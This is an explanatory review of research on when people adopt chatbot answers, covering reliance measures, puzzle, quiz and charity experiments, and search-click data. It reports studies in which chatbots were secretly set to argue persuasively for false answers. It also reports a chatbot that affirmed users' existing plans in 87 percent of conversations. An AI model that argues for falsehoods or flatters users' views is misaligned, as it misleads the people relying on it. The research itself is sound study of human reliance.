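# Why users adopt a language model's answer, and when relying on it is rational

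## What does it mean to rely on a model's answer, and how is it measured?

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary prose, and the public uses them through chatbots such as ChatGPT. People ask them for facts, advice and help at work. Many of the answers are right and some are wrong, but right and wrong answers look much alike, so users have to decide each time whether to adopt the model's answer. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction call this decision reliance, and they study it with methods that come mostly from older work on how people take advice from each other.

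Suppose someone wants to know whether Colombia or Germany has more people. Her hunch is Colombia, but she asks a chatbot and it answers Germany. She has no atlas to check, and she has to write down one of the two countries.

### Trust and reliance

If she writes "Germany", she has relied on the model. Reliance is acting on a model's answer. An observer can see it directly, unlike trust, which is her belief that the model's answers will be right or helpful. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, use Lee and See's standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she has something to lose.

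She could trust the chatbot and still stick with Colombia because she feels sure of her answer. She could also write Germany without much trust in the chatbot, because the question hardly matters and she wants to move on. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on AI.

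Trust and reliance are only loosely related, so a questionnaire about trust is not enough to measure reliance. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) gave 410 Americans 40 questions each of the Colombia-or-Germany kind, showed them an answer attributed to ChatGPT, and let them change their own. The answers came from earlier human participants, which let the researchers control how often they were right. People who reported more trust in the advice on this task took it more often, with a correlation of 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation between people. For trust in ChatGPT's advice generally, the correlation was 0.41, or about a sixth of the variation. Participants who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported more general trust in it, but they took its advice no more often, and if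 anything slightly less.

Asking people how much they rely on a model is not a much better measure of their behavior than asking how much they trust it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' own ratings of how far they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations. Trust and reliance differed most clearly in interviews with students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026). The students trusted human experts more but relied on AI more, partly because approaching an expert is socially harder. These interviews show that trust and reliance can diverge, but not how often they do. Still, a survey finding that people distrust chatbots is poor evidence that they ignore them.

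### Two experimental designs

In most experiments on reliance, a participant answers a question, often with a confidence rating, then sees the model's advice and gives a final answer. Researchers call this the judge-advisor design, with the participant as judge. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, traces the design to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. Twenty of the studies used some version of it. Four, some of them as part of larger projects, showed participants the question and the advice together. Because these participants gave no first answer, researchers can't tell whether the advice changed their minds.

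The advice can also be a conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 two-option questions on topics such as physics and probability. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with a live chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. Without telling participants, the researchers had prompted the chatbot to argue for an assigned answer, which was sometimes false.

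In the other main design, participants choose whether to consult the model. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a chatbot available beside it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. In an interview with PsyPost, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw defends this design by arguing that showing people an AI answer differs from letting them decide whether, when and how to ask.

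He has a point about realism, since few people write down their own answer before opening a chatbot. But the realistic procedure also makes the results harder to interpret. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles, and the researchers counted someone as following or overriding the chatbot only on those. Their figures therefore describe people who had chosen to ask, presumably often because they were stuck. The procedure also collected no first answer, so a participant who would have reached the chatbot's answer alone counts as having followed it. A separate group of 121 people without a chatbot shows how well participants do unaided on average, but not what any particular person would have answered on a particular puzzle.

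Records of real conversations, an alternative to both designs, contain what users type next. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that these records leave users' private beliefs and later decisions mostly unobserved.

### Reading the measures off one table

Suppose the woman with the Colombia hunch answers 100 such two-option questions, each once alone and again after seeing the chatbot's answer. The numbers here are invented.

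| | Same answer from the start | Differed; she follows the model | Differed; she rejects the model's answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 52 | 21 | 7 | 80 |
| Model wrong | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 64 | 27 | 9 | 100 |

The model is right on 80 questions. Without the model, she is right on 60, so her unaided accuracy is 60 percent. Those 60 are the 52 questions both got right and the 8 that only she got right. After seeing the advice, she is right on 75 (52 + 21 + 2).

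Her adoption rate is the share of all questions on which she submits the model's answer, which is 64 plus 27, or 91 percent. Her reliance level is the probability that she goes with the model when they differ, which is 27 out of 36, or 75 percent. Many papers call these the agreement fraction and the switch fraction.

The gap between 91 and 75 comes entirely from the first column. On those 64 questions she already held the model's answer, and she would have submitted it with the chatbot switched off. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the reliance level only over disagreements for this reason. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, likewise restrict their measures of appropriate reliance to questions where the first answer and the advice differ. One experiment, *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, builds the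 restriction into the procedure and shows advice only when it contradicts the participant. (Agreement may still do something, such as make her more confident. It just isn't a case of taking the model's answer over her own.)

With real data the correction can be large. In the experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, the advice conflicted with the participant's first answer on 38.57 percent of questions, and participants switched on 58.30 percent of those. Assuming nobody dropped an answer that the advice supported, about 84 percent of final answers matched the advice. A report could accurately say that people "went with ChatGPT" 84 percent or 58 percent of the time, but the two figures leave very different impressions.

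People may switch to the model's answer without being influenced by it. Someone who was nearly guessing might well have picked the other option if asked twice. Jones and colleagues account for this with a chance baseline of (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's confidence in her first answer, from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. At a confidence of 0.6, the expected rate of switching by chance is 20 percent. For their main tests, they picked questions on which participants were especially unsure, and the baseline averaged 40 percent. A reliance level of 40 percent on those questions would therefore not have been evidence of influence. The correction generously assumes that people report their confidence accurately, but it is better than making no correction.

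### Following wrong answers and rejecting right ones

The measures so far don't depend on whether the model was right. The usual way to account for this is to label each decision by its outcome. Outcome-based over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer from the model, and outcome-based under-reliance is rejecting a right one. In the table, she dropped her own right answer for the model's wrong one 6 times and kept her own wrong answer when the model was right 7 times.

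Studies turn those counts into rates in different ways. Raees and Papangelis sort their 22 studies by the view of reliance behind them. Ten take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts every acceptance of a wrong answer, even when the user had already made the same mistake. By that measure, the user over-relied on 18 of the 20 questions the model got wrong, or 90 percent. Another ten follow a 2023 proposal by Schemmer and colleagues to count only disagreements. She over-relied in 6 of the 8 disagreements where the model was wrong, or 75 percent. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same 6 by all 36 disagreements, which gives 17 percent. Because the same user's answers can produce all three rates, an over-reliance rate means very little unless the reader knows which answers were counted and what they were divided by.

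Researchers also disagree about terms. If a user starts out wrong, the model is right, and she switches to its answer, most researchers would call that appropriate reliance. The remaining two studies use a scheme that classifies reliance by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the user. In that scheme, the same switch is called "beneficial over-reliance".

Schemmer and colleagues propose two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often she switches when the model is right and she was wrong, here 21 out of 28, or 75 percent. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her answer when she was right and the model is wrong, here 2 out of 8, or 25 percent. Together, the rates show that she follows the model in 75 percent of disagreements whether it is right or wrong, which can't be seen from her overall reliance level. She therefore shows no discrimination, which is the ability to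 tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Why a high adoption rate settles nothing

With the same totals of 27 switches and 9 refusals, a user's score can vary depending on which questions she switches on. A user who is excellent at spotting errors would keep all 8 of her right answers and wrongly refuse just one correction, finishing with 87 right, ahead of the model's 80. A user who is very bad at it would give up all 8 right answers and use all 9 refusals on questions where the model was right, finishing with 71. Both have an adoption rate of 91 percent and a reliance level of 75 percent, the same as the woman in the table, who finished with 75 right.

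The spread in accuracy can be far wider. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a model that is right two-thirds of the time and a user who follows it two-thirds of the time. If she rejects only its wrong answers, and corrects them, she is right on everything. If she rejects only right answers, her accuracy is 33.3 percent. As the adoption rate approaches 100 percent, the range shrinks because her accuracy converges on the model's. Even then, the rate doesn't show whether she decided well. To judge that, one needs to know the model's accuracy and what hers would have been without it.

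Guo and colleagues would judge a user's decision by comparing the user with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, rather than by counting right and wrong answers. It isn't obvious that such counts, including final accuracy, are the right test of a decision.

### When the answer is a number

Plenty of questions have answers that a user can move towards without adopting. For these, researchers use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from her first estimate to the model's that she covers when she revises:

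weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

Say she guesses that Colombia has 40 million people, the chatbot's figure is 52 million, and she settles on 49 million. She has moved 9 million of a possible 12 million, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice and a weight of 1 means she adopted it outright. (Raees and Papangelis's appendix prints the fraction upside down, so that ignoring the advice would mean dividing by zero.)

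The weight can also be interpreted as a belief about precision. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) treats the revised estimate as an average of the user's estimate and the model's, each weighted in proportion to how precise she thinks its source is. A weight of *w* on the model's estimate then implies that she considers the model *w*/(1 − *w*) times as precise as herself. This ratio is three at a weight of 0.75 and infinite at a weight of 1. This is one of the few cases where something like trust can be inferred from behaviour, though only if she does combine estimates this way.

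The measure can give meaningless values when the first estimate is close to the advice. If her first guess had been 51 million and she had then moved down to 49 million, her weight of advice would be −2, which makes no sense as a measure of reliance. Mean weights can also mislead, because different behaviours can produce the same mean. Love and colleagues report that judge-advisor studies typically find a mean weight of about 0.3. People could produce that mean by always moving 30 percent of the way towards the advice, or by ignoring it 70 percent of the time and adopting it fully the other 30 percent. When Soll and Larrick plotted the individual weights in their data, they found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. But simple averaging fit best in Love and colleagues' experiment, where 89 people estimated the proportions of coloured pixels with a bot's help. The mix of strategies therefore varies by task,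 and a mean weight needs to be reported with its distribution.

### Beyond questions with an answer key

All of these measures need a question with a definite answer and a moment when the user accepts or rejects the model's answer, and much chatbot use has neither. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user choosing between two options who gets arguments for both but no recommendation, or who accepts the model's argument but doesn't follow its conclusion. A switch fraction can't show whether she relied on the model. For writing and similar work, they suggest comparing the user's draft with her final text, for instance by counting the edits between them. For advice, they suggest checking days or weeks later whether she got what she wanted.

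Studies of that kind are still scarce. Raees and Papangelis found that research on appropriate reliance has mostly used classification tasks with a fixed correct answer. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers and 7 used a simulated AI system. The field therefore has better measurements of reliance for questions like "Colombia or Germany?" than for cases where someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her job.

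## How often do people adopt a model's answer?

People who ask a chatbot for help with a hard puzzle usually submit its answer, even when it is wrong. The main evidence comes from three experiments by Shaw and Nave, who registered their hypotheses before collecting data from 1,372 participants in total. However, expert quiz players rarely drop a right answer for a model's wrong one. People deciding how much to give to charity rate a chatbot's advice highly but give about as much as people who got no advice.

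### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave took their puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave a short explanation with each answer, including the wrong ones the researchers had secretly set it to give.

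In Study 1, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

Across all the puzzles with a faulty chatbot, including those on which people didn't consult it, participants adopted its answer about 42 percent of the time. Many of them would have been wrong anyway, since the group without a chatbot solved only 45.8 percent of the puzzles.

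Participants' accuracy is a better measure of the harm. With the chatbot available, they got 71.0 percent of puzzles right when it was accurate and 31.5 percent when it was faulty. Those averages include puzzles on which people didn't consult the chatbot, but a rough calculation can separate them. When the chatbot was accurate, following it accounts for about 50 of the 71 percentage points. The other 21 came from the 46 percent of puzzles that people tackled alone, so they solved about 45 percent of those, the same as the group without a chatbot. If they did equally well alone when the chatbot was faulty, they solved only about 19 percent of the puzzles on which they consulted it.

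Out of 100 consultations with a faulty chatbot, about 46 would have ended in a right answer without it, and about 19 did with it, a reduction of roughly 27. That is a large effect, but much smaller than a reader might infer from "80 percent followed wrong advice."

Access to the chatbot also made people more sure of themselves, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Their average confidence was 77.0 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65.3 without it. People who happened to face more wrong answers weren't reliably less confident.

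### Time pressure, pay and feedback

Study 2 had 485 participants, about half of whom had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Study 3 had 450 participants. About half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether they had solved it. Everyone in both studies also did one puzzle without the chatbot, and the last column below shows those results.

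| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Accuracy without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 45.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% |

People opened the chatbot no more often under a deadline (49.9 percent of puzzles) than without one (53.9 percent), and Shaw and Nave found no reliable change in how well they told right answers from wrong ones. But accurate answers helped more under the deadline. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, those under time pressure solved 71.3 percent of puzzles when the chatbot was accurate and 12.1 percent when it was faulty. Without a chatbot, participants under the same deadline solved 32.6 percent.

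A bonus and feedback made people more selective about the chatbot's answers. They rejected 42.3 percent of wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent without the bonus and feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right ones, so they hadn't simply become warier of the chatbot. The experiment can't show whether the bonus or the feedback helped, because participants received both together. Frequent users in this group still solved only 40.6 percent of puzzles when the chatbot was faulty, while participants with the same incentives solved 64.2 percent without a chatbot.

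### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour behind these results cognitive surrender, in which people hand judgment, effort and responsibility over to an AI and adopt its output with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people delegate part of a task but keep thinking about it, as they do when using a calculator. In their view, surrender is not necessarily irrational, because deferring to a statistically better source can be the best policy.

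The definition concerns what goes on in a person's head, which Shaw and Nave infer from the person's answers. They counted it as surrender when someone consulted a faulty chatbot and submitted its answer, and as offloading when someone rejected the faulty answer and solved the puzzle. Across the three studies, 73.2 percent of consultations with a faulty chatbot were surrender by this test and 19.7 percent were offloading. In the other 7.1 percent, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one.

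This is a loose proxy because it counts people who had already reached the same wrong answer on their own and misses anyone who copied a right answer without reading the question. The experiments show that people often adopt wrong answers from a chatbot they have chosen to consult, but how often they do so without thinking is much less certain.

In Study 1, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a scale of trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer from the chatbot. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds. Study 2 replicated the link with trust but not the link with intelligence, which reappeared when Shaw and Nave pooled all three studies. In the pooled data, people who enjoy effortful thinking were also somewhat less affected by the chatbot's errors. Participants filled in the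 trust scale after the puzzles, so the link with trust may partly reflect people reporting more trust in the chatbot because they had relied on it.

### People who already have an answer

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, competed alongside AI systems. On one type of question, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer for points. The AI systems' accuracy ranged from about 30 to 80 percent.

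The teams' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, close to the unaided accuracy of Shaw and Nave's participants. Their final answers were right 81.7 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent for an AI system picked at random. When teams started with a right answer, the AI led them to give it up only 1.7 percent of the time.

When an expert team had no answer or wasn't confident, which was about half the time, it still adopted an AI answer in 96.3 percent of cases. Only 7.7 percent of all final answers matched neither system's suggestion. By adoption rate alone, the experts look at least as dependent on AI as the puzzle solvers, but unlike the puzzle solvers, they mostly kept answers they already had right.

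The 1.7 percent figure still slightly overstates how well the teams did, because it includes questions on which the AI systems were also right. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, which is closer to consulting a faulty chatbot, teams abandoned right answers a little over 10 percent of the time. That is far below the rough calculation from Study 1, in which people lost 27 of every 46 right answers, or nearly 60 percent, after consulting a faulty chatbot.

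Several things could explain this. The quiz teams had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, they could talk it over, and they had two systems to compare. The type of question probably mattered too. Quiz players who know an answer usually know that they know it, but the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem feels right. We can't tell from the tournaments how much each of these mattered.

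Gor and colleagues also report that, overall, teams missed only 3.9 percent of the chances for the AI to help them, and conclude that experts err more by ignoring good advice than by taking bad advice. But when one of the two systems repeated a team's own wrong answer, the team failed to take the right answer 64.5 percent of the time. Agreement from an AI system evidently made these players much harder to correct.

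A settled preference may protect people from being swayed by a model, much as knowledge does. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won it. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody (572 participants in total, including the human advisers). People rated the chatbot as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by around 0.9 standard deviations. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no discussion. These differences in donations were small enough to be chance, though the data don't rule out a modest effect.

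The chatbot put little pressure on these people to change their plans. It affirmed what the person was already planning in 87 percent of conversations, against 47 percent for human advisers, and it never challenged anyone outright. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. Because the model mostly returned people's own answers, the study provides little evidence about whether they would resist or adopt advice they disagreed with.

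### What users do after reading an answer

In everyday use, people rarely give a final answer that researchers can record, so researchers look at what they do next. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* covers 368,644 user replies to answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. The replies come from two collections of real conversations, one that users had shared publicly and one that ChatGPT users had agreed to contribute. Users asked for support ("What is your source?") or disputed the answer in 28.7 percent of the replies, and carried on without doing either in the rest.

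A user who carries on with the conversation may not have believed the answer, so this doesn't establish an adoption rate of about 71 percent. She may have checked the claim in another window, which the records wouldn't show because they don't include clicks or browsing outside the chat. She may also have doubted the answer but decided not to argue, or needed only a different part of it. The records also leave out answers that got no reply, so they miss both users who believed the answer and closed the chat and users who gave up in frustration. The 28.7 percent aren't all rejections either, since a user can ask "Are you sure?", get a yes from the model, and then adopt the answer.

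Rates also varied so much between conversations that the average doesn't describe a typical one. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned more than 70 percent of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing. One likely reason is that users find out immediately when code doesn't run, but may not notice a weak paragraph. A language model labelled the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it had marked as checks or challenges. Nobody measured how many it missed, so the true share could be higher.

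Browsing records capture some of the checking that chat logs miss. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb et al., 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary placed above the ordinary results. People clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1 percent of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 percent for pages without one.

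The 1 percent covers only the first three sources in each summary, so it may be slightly low. The comparison between pages is observational, and Google shows summaries more often for longer searches and for questions, but the differences remained when Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the wording and length of the search. Experimental evidence from August 2026 supports the same conclusion. Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research*, describes a paper by Wang and colleagues which, according to its title, found that AI in search reduces visits to publishers. Clicking may have increased slightly since 2025. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery* gives figures from a marketing agency, which used a different measure and found that the click rate rose from 1.3 percent in December 2025 to 2.4 percent in February 2026.

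People report clicking much more than this. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, 42 percent of chatbot users in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of news audiences said they always or often click through. News readers may be more careful than people searching Google for a recipe, but people probably also overstate how often they click. They also click for reasons other than checking the answer. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 44 percent of the chatbot users in the same survey who click through said they do it to verify facts.

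Asking people to judge an answer's accuracy doesn't reliably get them to open its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on about 12 percent of ChatGPT's references, the highest rate for any of the nine, though the sample is too small to give a precise rate.

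Leaving an AI summary's sources unopened is only limited evidence that someone adopted its answer, because people clicked no result on about 85 percent of search pages even without a summary. Some searches need no click, and some readers will have recognised the answer as right. The browsing data do show that when people believe an AI summary, it is almost never because they have just read the pages it cites.

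### From algorithm aversion to chatbots

Older research gave reason to expect more resistance, since the mean weight of advice in judge-advisor experiments was typically only about 0.3. Shaw and Nave recount mixed findings on computer advice. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, a tendency they called algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people frequently prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's on structured tasks, which they called algorithm appreciation.

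The advice has changed since then. The algorithms in that older work mostly produced a forecast or an estimate for one kind of problem. A chatbot will answer almost anything, gives reasons, and is available when someone gets stuck. Seeing it fail also seems to have a milder effect. In Study 3, people who learned after every puzzle whether they had been right kept following the chatbot's good answers but followed its bad ones less often.

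Aversion hasn't disappeared, though. On another type of question in the quiz tournaments, AI systems could answer for the team without consulting the players, who could mute them. One system interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90 percent confidence. The answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to have it muted. Muting was usually sensible. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have by leaving their AI systems on. A muted system could no longer answer for the team, but the players still saw its suggestions on the questions they answered together.

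### Where adoption is high

People adopt a model's answer most often when they have no firm answer of their own. Unsure quiz teams took an AI answer 96.3 percent of the time, and many people who opened the chat in the puzzle experiments were probably unsure too. People adopt the model's answer much less often when it would mean giving up something they already know. The charity study suggests that people may also keep to settled plans, but a chatbot that argued against those plans would be a better test.

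How often people adopt a model's answer also depends on whether they ask for one. In Study 2, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chat at most once, and their accuracy didn't depend noticeably on whether the chatbot was right. They scored almost the same on the intelligence test as the people who used the chat more, but they trusted AI less.

For people to adopt wrong answers at a high rate, the errors must also be hard to notice. Errors in Shaw and Nave's puzzles were hard to notice almost by design, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people were already inclined to give. The same is probably true of many everyday questions, because people tend to ask a chatbot about things they don't know and so can't easily judge the reply. The chat logs and click records are consistent with this, but they can't confirm it unless we know which answers were wrong.

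## Does adoption follow the model's actual accuracy?

People rely more on an accurate model than on an inaccurate one after they learn which past answers were right. Without that feedback, students in recent experiments were about as likely to follow a chatbot that had always been wrong as one that had always been right. People are somewhat better at noticing when a particular answer is wrong, but not good enough to beat a model that is right three times out of four.

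Adoption can follow accuracy between models, between subjects or between single answers. Suppose the woman with the Colombia hunch uses two chatbots, one right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. If she relies more on the better one, her reliance follows accuracy between models. If she trusts a chatbot on history but not on chess, because it is accurate on history and bad at chess, her reliance follows accuracy between subjects. If the answers she rejects are mostly the wrong ones, she shows discrimination between single answers.

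A user can have one of these abilities without the others. She might know each chatbot's score exactly and still not know which answers are wrong, or she might catch several errors and never conclude that the chatbot is unreliable. Both happened in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

### Learning from a chatbot's record

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments in which a live chatbot argued for answers the researchers had assigned it. In a participant's first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, so the share of participants who switched measures reliance.

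| Experiment | Question in the fifth conversation | Feedback | Chatbot always right so far | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was very unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the participant was very unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | One the participant had right and was surest of | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | One the participant had right and was surest of | No | 38% | – | 48% |
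| 4 | One the participant was sure of, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and they relied more on chatbots with better records. The difference was clear between the always-right and always-wrong chatbots, but the sample was too small to establish that the half-right one differed from either. Still, 61 percent of students followed a chatbot that had just been wrong four times in a row. With only two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, so a student who had noticed the pattern should have kept her own answer.

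Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students and no feedback, and the chatbot's record made no difference to whether they adopted its answer. Because the two experiments took place at different times, Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback. It also made the test harder by using a fifth question that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent. With feedback, 67 percent of students switched to the chatbot's answer when the chatbot had always been right, and 21 percent did when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

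In Experiment 3 the chatbot's fifth answer was always wrong, so the 67 percent were people who gave up a correct answer they were almost certain of for a wrong one from a chatbot that had been right every time before. They had judged the model sensibly, but its record misled them on this question.

Experiment 2 produced the opposite result. In the first four conversations, students who disagreed with the chatbot switched to its answer 83 percent of the time if it was always right and 53 percent of the time if it was always wrong. The gap was similar in the first conversation alone, before the chatbot had a track record, so students were probably responding to its arguments. By the fifth conversation, on a question they were unsure about, both groups followed the chatbot equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to decide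 that the chatbot was unreliable.

The students' opinions of the chatbot followed its accuracy better than their behaviour did. Even without feedback in Experiment 2, they thought the always-right chatbot had made fewer errors than the other two. In Experiment 1, those who had talked to the always-wrong chatbot rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, although most had just taken its advice.

The no-feedback results look worse for users than they are, because the design removed the best clue to the chatbot's quality. People can judge an adviser partly by whether she agrees with them about things they know. Of the first four questions, each student had confidently got two right and two wrong. The always-right and always-wrong chatbots therefore each agreed with the student on two questions and disagreed on two, so their records looked alike to a student without feedback.

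Jones and colleagues recognise that this may explain why their students learned less than participants in earlier experiments with other kinds of advice. In ordinary use, a person's confident answers are probably right more than half the time, so they would notice sooner that a chatbot was unreliable if it kept contradicting them. But on subjects they don't know, they can learn little about a chatbot's accuracy from whether it agrees with them.

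Other features of the experiments limit how far the results apply. Unlike any real chatbot, this one was wrong every time, and it had instructions to argue persuasively for its false answers. Participants got no reward for correct answers, and each had only five short conversations.

### Confidence, bare hints and human advisers

Being sure of a right answer gave people some protection against the chatbot's wrong one. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the truth of the chatbot's claim was independent of its record. They estimated that a person who starts out right has an 82 percent chance of switching to the wrong answer if they are 50 percent confident, and a 60 percent chance if they are 90 percent confident. Confidence makes less difference for people who start out wrong, whose chance of switching to the right answer falls from 83 to 77 percent over the same range.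 True arguments are therefore barely more likely than false ones to change people's minds when they are unsure, but about 17 points more likely when they are very sure.

That protection depends on the confidence being justified. These questions were deliberately tricky, and 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly but were no better at resisting the chatbot.

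Conversation also makes people more likely to adopt an answer. In Experiment 3, half of the students got a one-line hint, labelled as coming from an AI assistant, instead of a discussion. Across all conditions, 17 percent followed the hint on the fifth question, compared with 42 percent who followed the chatbot after talking to it. Feedback on past accuracy had much the same effect in both groups. With feedback, students followed a hint 25 percent of the time if the earlier hints had all been right and 6 percent if they had all been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 percent. People may therefore simply be learning from the record that answers from this source tend to be right, which doesn't require any rapport with the chatbot.

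A bare hint gives students no chance to notice a bad argument. In the first four rounds of Experiment 3, without feedback, students switched to right answers far more often than to wrong ones after a conversation (81 against 48 percent). After a hint, they switched to wrong answers slightly more often than to right ones (32 against 25 percent).

Experiment 4 compared the chatbot, now running on GPT-5, with human advisers. The 263 decision-makers came from an online panel, and all received feedback. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them from the start, they ended up with the chatbot's answer 83 percent of the time and a human adviser's 65 percent. The gap was wider in first conversations where the adviser disagreed, at 83 percent for the chatbot and 50 percent for human advisers.

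Reliance on the chatbot was 90 percent after four right answers but only 55 percent after two right and two wrong. For human advisers with the same records, it was 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. But these advisers were other participants, who had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them and often knew little about the subject. One supported a true claim by explaining that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". Because the comparison was between a fluent chatbot and a layperson, it doesn't show whether people would prefer the chatbot to an expert.

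### Telling people how accurate the model is

A user without feedback could still learn a model's accuracy if someone told her. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested this on an older kind of AI system that makes a single type of prediction. In the study, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in a speed-dating event would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw the model's and could then change her own. Some read that the model had been 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent accurate on earlier data, and others read nothing about its accuracy. All of them saw the same model predictions.

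People who read that the model was 90 or 95 percent accurate followed it more than those who read 60 or 70 percent or no figure. Halfway through, everyone saw their own score so far and the model's, which was 80 percent. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in reliance before people saw these scores and 1.4 percent afterwards. A ten-cent bonus for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

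In two further experiments, Yin and colleagues varied how well the model did in the first half. When it got only 55 percent right, they could no longer detect any difference afterwards between people who had read that its accuracy was 60 percent and people who had read that it was 90 percent. When it got everything right, the stated accuracy still mattered. In the last experiment, everyone saw the same predictions in the second half, but people who had seen the model score higher earlier followed it more, whatever its stated accuracy. Participants seem to have relied on the model more if it had scored better than they had, although this comes from an exploratory analysis.

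So people can respond to differences in quality between models without learning which individual answers were right, since one screen with two scores was enough. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), another early experiment, found that trust followed accuracy. It compared several versions of classifiers with three levels of accuracy, and users never trusted a version of a less accurate classifier more than a version of a more accurate one.

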